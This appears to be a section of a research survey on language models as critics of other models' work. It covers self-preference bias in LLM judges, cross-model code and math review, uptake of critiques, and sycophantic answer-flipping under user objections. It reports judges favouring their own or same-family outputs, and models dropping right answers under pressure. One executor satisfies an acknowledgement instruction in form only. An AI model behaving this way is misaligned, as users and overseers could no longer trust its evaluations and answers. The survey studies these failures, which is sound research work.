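A developer can train a model specifically as a critic instead of prompting an ordinary one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained on human feedback to point out problems in code. Human raters preferred its critiques to those of human reviewers in 63% of cases where the code contained naturally occurring model errors, and it caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. It also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with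 CriticGPT caught about as many real bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

### A preference that survives a fresh context

Models can favour their own text even in a new conversation that doesn't identify who wrote what. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 pairs of news summaries, one by the model doing the judging and one by another model or a person. Each model tended to prefer its own. For any two of the models, their preferences for their own summaries over each other's added up to more than 100%, so at least one of them must have overrated its own.

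GPT-4 could also pick out its own summary with 73.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 in ways that changed how well they recognised their own summaries, and the models' preference for those summaries rose and fell almost linearly with recognition. The researchers think recognition causes the preference, although they accept the correlation doesn't prove it.

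Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, offer a simpler explanation: models rate text higher when it seems familiar. They used chat answers that people had already compared in pairs. GPT-4 agreed with people 94.5% of the time when they preferred its answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other one. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. People preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, while GPT-4 chose its own, which began by explaining that it couldn't see physical objects.

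To test the explanation, Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity, which is low when a text is predictable to a model. Most of the open models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did, even when the models hadn't written those answers. They couldn't measure perplexity for GPT-4, which had the largest bias, so the explanation is less certain there. If the explanation is right, a different critic will help less when it writes much like the model that wrote the work. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) also found that the style of an answer and the judge's later training data can both affect the bias.

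The preference also extends to related models. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models rate one another's answers to 596 prompts, and used ratings by trained people to account for quality. Their regression can be simplified to:

model's rating = baseline + β × human rating + γ (if the answer is its own) + λ (if it comes from the same family)

Here β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. If β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and the baseline is zero, a judge gives an answer that humans rated 0.5 a score of 0.65 if it wrote the answer and 0.40 if an unrelated model did. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers and those of other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias towards their own answers, and Llama 3 8B underrated its own. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports that other researchers have since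 found that judges favour models from their own family even when following a rubric. A newer or cheaper model from the same company as the model that wrote the answer may therefore be a poor choice of independent critic.

Some self-preference is justified, however. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one could be right to choose its own answer every time. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) tested this on questions with known answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but those answers were often better. Harmful self-preference, in which a model favours its own wrong answer, persisted mainly on questions the model was bad at answering, which is where it most needs a critic. Longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

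It is less clear how much this matters for code. Khullar and colleagues found that models showed almost no leniency towards their own patches when reviewing them in a new conversation, perhaps because a patch either works or doesn't, while judging summaries and chat answers depends more on taste.

### One copy and one outsider

In 2026, two experiments compared a fresh copy of the author model with a different model on the same work. In the first, Song gave the 30 works with planted errors to GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and fresh copies of Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had written them. None of the other models had a significantly higher F1 than the fresh copies of Opus. But one Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 planted errors, significantly more than the 64 found by two Opus reviews (adjusted p = 0.006).

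The mixed pair may have done better because GPT-5.4 is a better reviewer, rather than because it is a different model from Opus. Its single review in that comparison found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. On the 29 works where every GPT-5.4 session succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, which isn't a significant difference. The comparison also used Opus's best run. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and the Opus pairs between 30.0% and 42.7%.

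As in the worked example, the two models tended to miss the same errors. GPT-5.4 missed 57% of all the planted errors, but 69% of those that Opus had missed. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 54 errors, but both missed 65. This doesn't necessarily mean that the two models have similar knowledge, because some errors may be hard for any reviewer. Opus also planted the errors itself, so it presumably knew enough to recognise most of them. A fresh copy would probably do worse on real mistakes that come from a lack of knowledge.

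The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. On code, fresh Opus had an F1 of 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request and 29.8% without it. On tutorials, Opus fell to 24.5%, while GPT-5.4 scored above 40% with or without the request. On the tutorials, all six arrangements with an outside reviewer beat all four with Opus. There were only ten works of each kind, and Song didn't test these differences for significance.

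Outside reviewers also raised false alarms because of gaps in their own training data. A keyword search linked 187 of their 1,995 false alarms to this cause, and most of those were claims that a feature or tool specific to the author model didn't exist. A fresh copy of the author model is less likely to make that mistake because it has the same information about those tools.

### When the different model is the weaker one

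In the second experiment, Xiang and colleagues tested every pairing of Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex GPT-5.5 on programming contest problems. The reviewer received the problem and the draft in a standard prompt, and couldn't run the code. The rows in which a model reviews its own drafts make it possible to see what changing the model adds:

| Author | Reviewer | Solved by author alone | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Solved after review |
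|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 83 | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 104 |
| Codex | Codex | 83 | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 98 |
| Claude | Claude | 106 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 106 |
| Claude | Codex | 106 | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 96 |

When Codex was the author, most of the benefit came from having any reviewer. Another Codex instance added 15 solved problems and Claude added 21. Xiang and colleagues don't report a direct test of that difference, and six problems out of 116 could easily be chance. Claude's review also cost about twice as much, adding $0.25 per problem instead of $0.12.

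A developer with access to both models would have done better to use Claude alone, which solved two more problems than Claude reviewing Codex's drafts, at about half the cost ($0.23 per problem instead of $0.44).

When Claude wrote the programs, Codex was a clearly worse critic than a copy of Claude. Each critic fixed 3 of the 10 failures, so Codex's different training didn't help it repair more of them, but Codex broke 13 working programs while the copy broke 3. On 14 problems, only one of the two reviewed versions passed, and on 12 of those it was the copy's version, a statistically significant difference.

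The prompt may be part of the problem, because it required the reviewer to return a finished program. Xiang and colleagues read some of the cases and think Codex tended to replace a draft's whole approach when it was unsure. In one problem, it replaced a working method for finding medians with one that failed. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needs any change. They didn't count how often such rewrites happened, and they tested only one pair of models.

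Still, there is a general reason to expect a weaker critic to do harm. Kim and colleagues graded models using other models' answers as the answer key, and found that these judges underrated models more accurate than themselves. A judge that gets a question wrong marks the correct answer as a mistake, and a system that acts on that judgment replaces the correct answer with a wrong one.

An outside critic is usually chosen to catch more of the author's errors, but it can do that and still lower accuracy. Suppose an author model is right on 900 of 1,000 items. A fresh copy catches and fixes only 30 of the 100 errors, because it shares most of the author's weaknesses, but it spoils just 1% of the right answers, for a net gain of 21. A weaker model from another company catches and fixes 50 errors but spoils 6% of the right answers, for a net loss of 4.

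The strongest models tend to make similar mistakes, so a developer who looks for the critic least like the author model may end up with a weak one. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of model and judge against known answers. For a critic, that means testing it on the author model's real mistakes and on plenty of work that the author model got right.

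## What the author does with an outside critique

A separate critic that only writes comments depends on the author model to act on them. The author may ignore a valid criticism, or it may accept a mistaken one and spoil good work. Making the author more responsive to criticism tends to make it ignore fewer valid comments but accept more mistaken ones.

### Correct warnings that changed nothing

*Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured uptake on 4,181 competition problems from Omni-MATH, a mathematics benchmark with ten difficulty levels. It compared two ways of organising several copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI.

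In the pipeline, a planner breaks the problem down, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer either approves it or sends it back with a diagnosis and a suggested fix. The executor receives these comments in a separate advice field and decides whether to change its answer. In the peer group, three copies discuss the problem and can all see the current answer. Each can approve it, reject it or propose a replacement, and the group submits an answer only when all three approve.

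Both systems had up to three attempts at each problem. After a failed attempt, an evaluator that had the correct answer reported the failure and gave a hint. First-attempt accuracy is therefore a better measure of what the critics achieved by themselves.

| Arrangement | Right on first attempt (%) | Right within three attempts (%) | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 56.8 | not applicable | 18,385 |
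| One agent with retries | 57.4 | 78.8 | 48,123 |
| Pipeline | 72.8 | 85.2 | 400,351 |
| Peer group | 78.6 | 89.2 | 616,499 |

The pipeline used about 8 times as many tokens as the single agent with retries, and the group about 13 times as many. The comparison didn't include a majority vote that used as many tokens, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from criticism. On the two easiest levels, neither system beat the single agent by more than about two points.

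The group was more accurate even though its requests for revision were less reliable:

| Measure | Pipeline (%) | Peer group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for revision that concerned a wrong answer (precision) | 86.1 | 64.4 |
| Wrong answers that drew a request for revision (recall) | 75.4 | 87.2 |
| Answer changed after a correct warning (uptake) | 33.6 | 93.5 |
| Answer corrected after a correct warning | 5.1 | 28.6 |
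| Right answer survived a false alarm | 92.1 | 70.8 |

In one pipeline run, the reviewer even supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one.

Uptake here means only that the next answer changed. A warning counted as correct whenever the answer was wrong, even if the reviewer had misdiagnosed the fault, so some of the advice the executor ignored may have been bad.

Low uptake only partly explains the pipeline's poor repair rate. Dividing corrections by changes suggests that a changed answer was right about 15% of the time in the pipeline and 31% in the group. Even if the executor had changed its answer after every correct warning, at the same success rate it would have fixed only about 15% of the errors.

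The group also seems to have started with better answers. Based on the rates Yang and colleagues report, about 64% of the pipeline's answers were wrong before review, compared with 41% of the group's, partly because the pipeline had to retry more problems. Review then produced similar net gains, 5.8 points in the pipeline and 6.7 in the group. Much of the group's lead may therefore come from having three copies propose answers, as in the debate experiments.

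A smaller test with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, reversed the accuracy ranking. On 835 problems, the group had much higher uptake than the pipeline (74.2% versus 9.2%) but solved fewer of the problems (58.7% versus 65.6%). A single agent with retries solved 60.5%.

### Changing how the critique reaches the author

Yang and colleagues tried two changes to the pipeline. In the first, the executor had to begin by acknowledging the reviewer's comments. In the second, they put the comments into the executor's working context, next to the current answer.

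| Version of the pipeline | Right within three attempts (%) | Uptake (%) | Corrected after a correct warning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.2 | 33.6 | 5.1 |
| Forced acknowledgement | 82.5 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
| Comments in the working context | 86.3 | 24.7 | 4.4 |

Requiring the executor to acknowledge the critique lowered accuracy by 2.7 points. The researchers suggest that the executor could satisfy the instruction by writing the required sentence without changing its answer.

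Uptake was higher when the comments were put in the working context than with forced acknowledgement, but still lower than in the original pipeline. Accuracy was 1.1 points higher than in the original pipeline. Yang and colleagues think this version may have solved more problems before they reached a review, which would change which warnings the uptake figure covers. More rounds of internal review in the original pipeline also raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the gain isn't strong evidence for putting comments in the working context.

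The paper calls its evidence "directional rather than causal". That seems fair for the comparison between the two modified versions, but generous for the comparison with the original, where uptake moved in the wrong direction.

It isn't clear why the executor ignored so many correct warnings. It may have overlooked them or given them less weight than its own reasoning. Attachment to its own draft is a less likely cause, since in an earlier experiment four models accepted corrections to their own drafts about as readily as a fresh model would. But a program had verified those corrections, while the executor had only the reviewer's opinion.

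### Giving way to an objection

Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues tested the opposite failure in *Are You Sure?* (2023), using what they called the FlipFlop experiment. A model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer without offering evidence. The model could confirm its answer or change it. The experiment covered ten models, seven tasks and five wordings of the challenge, in 67,640 conversations.

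The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and accuracy fell by about 17 percentage points. Every model lost accuracy, from 1.3 points for Cohere's Command-XL to 35.1 for Claude 1.3, with GPT-4 losing 6.4. The wording made a large difference, as accuracy fell 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 after "I don't think so, are you sure?"

The models changed wrong answers more often than right ones. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about 2.9. But it started at about 88% accuracy, so the ratio would have to be above 7 to keep accuracy from falling, and some of the wrong answers it changed probably stayed wrong.

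Those models are obsolete, and more recent ones respond in very different ways. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed each conversation with and without the user's objection, which let them subtract the changes that would have happened anyway. On 240 short moral scenarios, the objections raised the share of changed verdicts by the following numbers of percentage points:

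| Model | Mild challenge, no alternative given | User fairly confident of the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.7 | 13.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2 | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 mini | 4.7 | 38.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.0 | 25.5 |

Opus 5 didn't change its answers under either kind of objection. Across ten of the models, the average correlation between the rankings for the two kinds of objection was close to zero. A developer who tests an author model by asking "are you sure?" therefore learns little about how it will respond to a critic that proposes a different answer.

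The moral scenarios had no answer key, so a changed verdict wasn't necessarily a mistake. On arithmetic questions, Sonnet 4.6 often responded to an objection by redoing the calculation. With four of the six polite objections, it showed its working in 70% to 91% of replies, compared with 15% when nobody objected. At least 84.6% of those replies ended on the correct side.

Haiku 4.5 usually switched its answer when the user stated the opposite one. It did so in 98% of replies that showed no working, and it was more likely to switch from a right answer than from a wrong one.

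Only six of the eleven models took the arithmetic test, and most ran without visible reasoning, so the results don't provide an overall accuracy drop to compare with FlipFlop's. Other recent evidence is also mixed. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that empty challenges turned right answers wrong without correcting wrong ones. *PARROT* (2025) describes an earlier study, SycEval, in which more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (2025) found that the larger models in a family gave way less, as did those trained for reasoning.

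### Objections that come with an argument

A critic usually gives reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, with reasoning turned off, on exam questions from MMLU. When a model answered correctly, they showed it an argument for one of the wrong options, with no user insisting that it was mistaken. The share of answers that switched ranged from 17.5% to 97.3% across the models, and was 23.4% for GPT-5.1.

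In a test with arguments from different models, the author model being challenged accounted for about 77% of the variation in switching, and the source of the argument accounted for 12%. Argument length made almost no difference on average. Models switched 7.1 points more often on average when told that they had written the argument themselves in an earlier session, so the arguments didn't need to be labelled as someone else's to be persuasive.

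Every argument in this experiment supported a wrong answer, so the experiment measures only how easily a critic can talk a model out of a right answer. A model that ignored all criticism would get a perfect score.

### Can a filter undo the harmful revisions?

A developer could let the author revise freely and then use a filter to undo the revisions that made the answer worse. Hu argues in *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) that identifying those revisions is as hard as knowing whether the author's first answer was right.

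The argument follows from the definition of a harmful revision, which is one that abandons a right answer. Among the answers that the model changed:

revision is harmful = first answer was right

A filter for harmful revisions might use the model's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave to its answer, or its internal activations. Any score for whether a revision is harmful is also a score for whether the first answer was right, so the filter can't separate harmful revisions from the rest any better than those signals separate right first answers from wrong ones.

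In one of Hu's examples, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that ice melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched its answer after being told that three peers had chosen the reverse. To block that revision, a filter would have to determine that heat flows from warm things to cold ones, which amounts to answering the question.

Hu measured how well such signals identified right answers in six model families and found AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.89. Most of the models were small, but the largest, with 72 billion parameters, reached only 0.81 on science questions and 0.67 on questions about common misconceptions. A confidence filter could catch about 95% of harmful revisions only by blocking most of the beneficial ones too. The models' written reasons for changing their answers were no help, with an AUROC of 0.46.

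Suppose revision fixes 60 wrong answers and spoils 40 right ones, for a net gain of 20. A filter with an AUROC of about 0.72, Hu's average, might block 36 of the harmful revisions but also 40 of the fixes. That leaves 20 fixes and 4 spoiled answers, a net gain of 16, which is worse than using no filter.

### When the critic brings new information

The peers in Hu's study supplied only votes and sometimes their confidence, whereas a real critic can also offer evidence and arguments. A revision is still harmful exactly when the first answer was right, because that follows from the definition. But the measured ceiling doesn't have to hold, because a filter can now use the critic's evidence as well as the author's confidence.

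If the first version of a program fails a valid test, it was wrong, however confident the author was. In the example with 60 fixes and 40 spoiled answers, a developer could accept only the revisions that followed a failed test. If the tests catch 45 of the 60 wrong answers and mistakenly fail 2 of the 40 right ones, the net gain is 43 right answers. The answer key in the 2023 self-correction experiments was the extreme case, since it prevented the models from losing any right answers.

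A critique without outside evidence may still help if it leads the author to do new work. When users challenged Sonnet 4.6's arithmetic without giving it new facts, it recalculated and usually reached the right answer. An argument alone is riskier. In Nikeghbal and colleagues' experiment, wrong arguments persuaded even the most stable model 17.5% of the time. The most useful critique is probably one the author can check, such as a failing input or a specific line of a calculation.

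Hu also recommends adding information before the revision, for example from an external verifier or retrieved documents. This is sound in principle, but the experiment didn't measure how much it helps. The measured improvement came from more varied peers. Harmful revisions were about 2.2 times as common when the peers unanimously supported a wrong answer as when the panel was mixed.

### Who should make the revision?

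The author can revise its work after reading the critique, the critic can revise it directly, or a third instance can choose between the draft and the revision. No experiment described here gives the same drafts and critiques to all three. The closest measurements are these:

| Who revises | Wrong work fixed | Right work spoiled |
|---|---|---|
| Author, in Yang and colleagues' pipeline | 11.0% | 3.5% |
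| Peers who must all approve, in Yang and colleagues' group | 25.7% | 6.5% |
| Claude as critic, on Codex's programs | 26 of 33 (79%) | 5 of 83 (6%) |
| Codex as critic, on Claude's programs | 3 of 10 (30%) | 13 of 106 (12%) |

The mathematics and programming rows aren't comparable because the tasks and models differ. In the mathematics experiment, letting every peer revise led to more repairs and more damage. By the break-even formula, at the measured rates, the pipeline helps when fewer than about 76% of answers are right before review, and the group helps when fewer than about 80% are. This fits the small gains on easy problems, although the rates probably vary with difficulty.

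A bad critic does less damage when the author revises, but the author may also ignore good advice. Its earlier reasoning can make it more resistant. Huang and Zhang placed full derivations in Sonnet 4.6's earlier answers to 21 groups of arithmetic questions. A correct derivation made the model less likely to abandon a right answer under pressure, but a flawed one also made it more likely to keep a wrong answer when users challenged it. The benefit of correct derivations wasn't clear on fresh questions, so this is only tentative evidence for giving the revision to an instance that hasn't seen the original reasoning.

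When the critic revises the work itself, its critique is always applied, and the result depends on whether the critic is good enough at the task. Claude improved Codex's programs, while Codex made Claude's worse overall. It is therefore reasonable to let a critic revise the work if it is stronger than the author, but a weaker critic should probably only report what it finds.

A third instance could recover some of the losses by choosing between the draft and the revision. When Codex revised Claude's programs, always choosing correctly would have solved 109 problems, three more than Claude's drafts did. A chooser that accepted all three fixes would still have to reject at least 11 of the 13 programs Codex broke to beat the drafts. Running tests might make that possible. A model that only reads the two versions has to work out whether the draft was right, though it can use its own knowledge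 instead of relying on the author's confidence.

Most measured results for a third instance come from debate. Liang's system, which has a judge, did well on deliberately misleading questions but lowered accuracy on average in tests by Smit and colleagues. Like an author, a judge can wrongly accept a persuasive objection.
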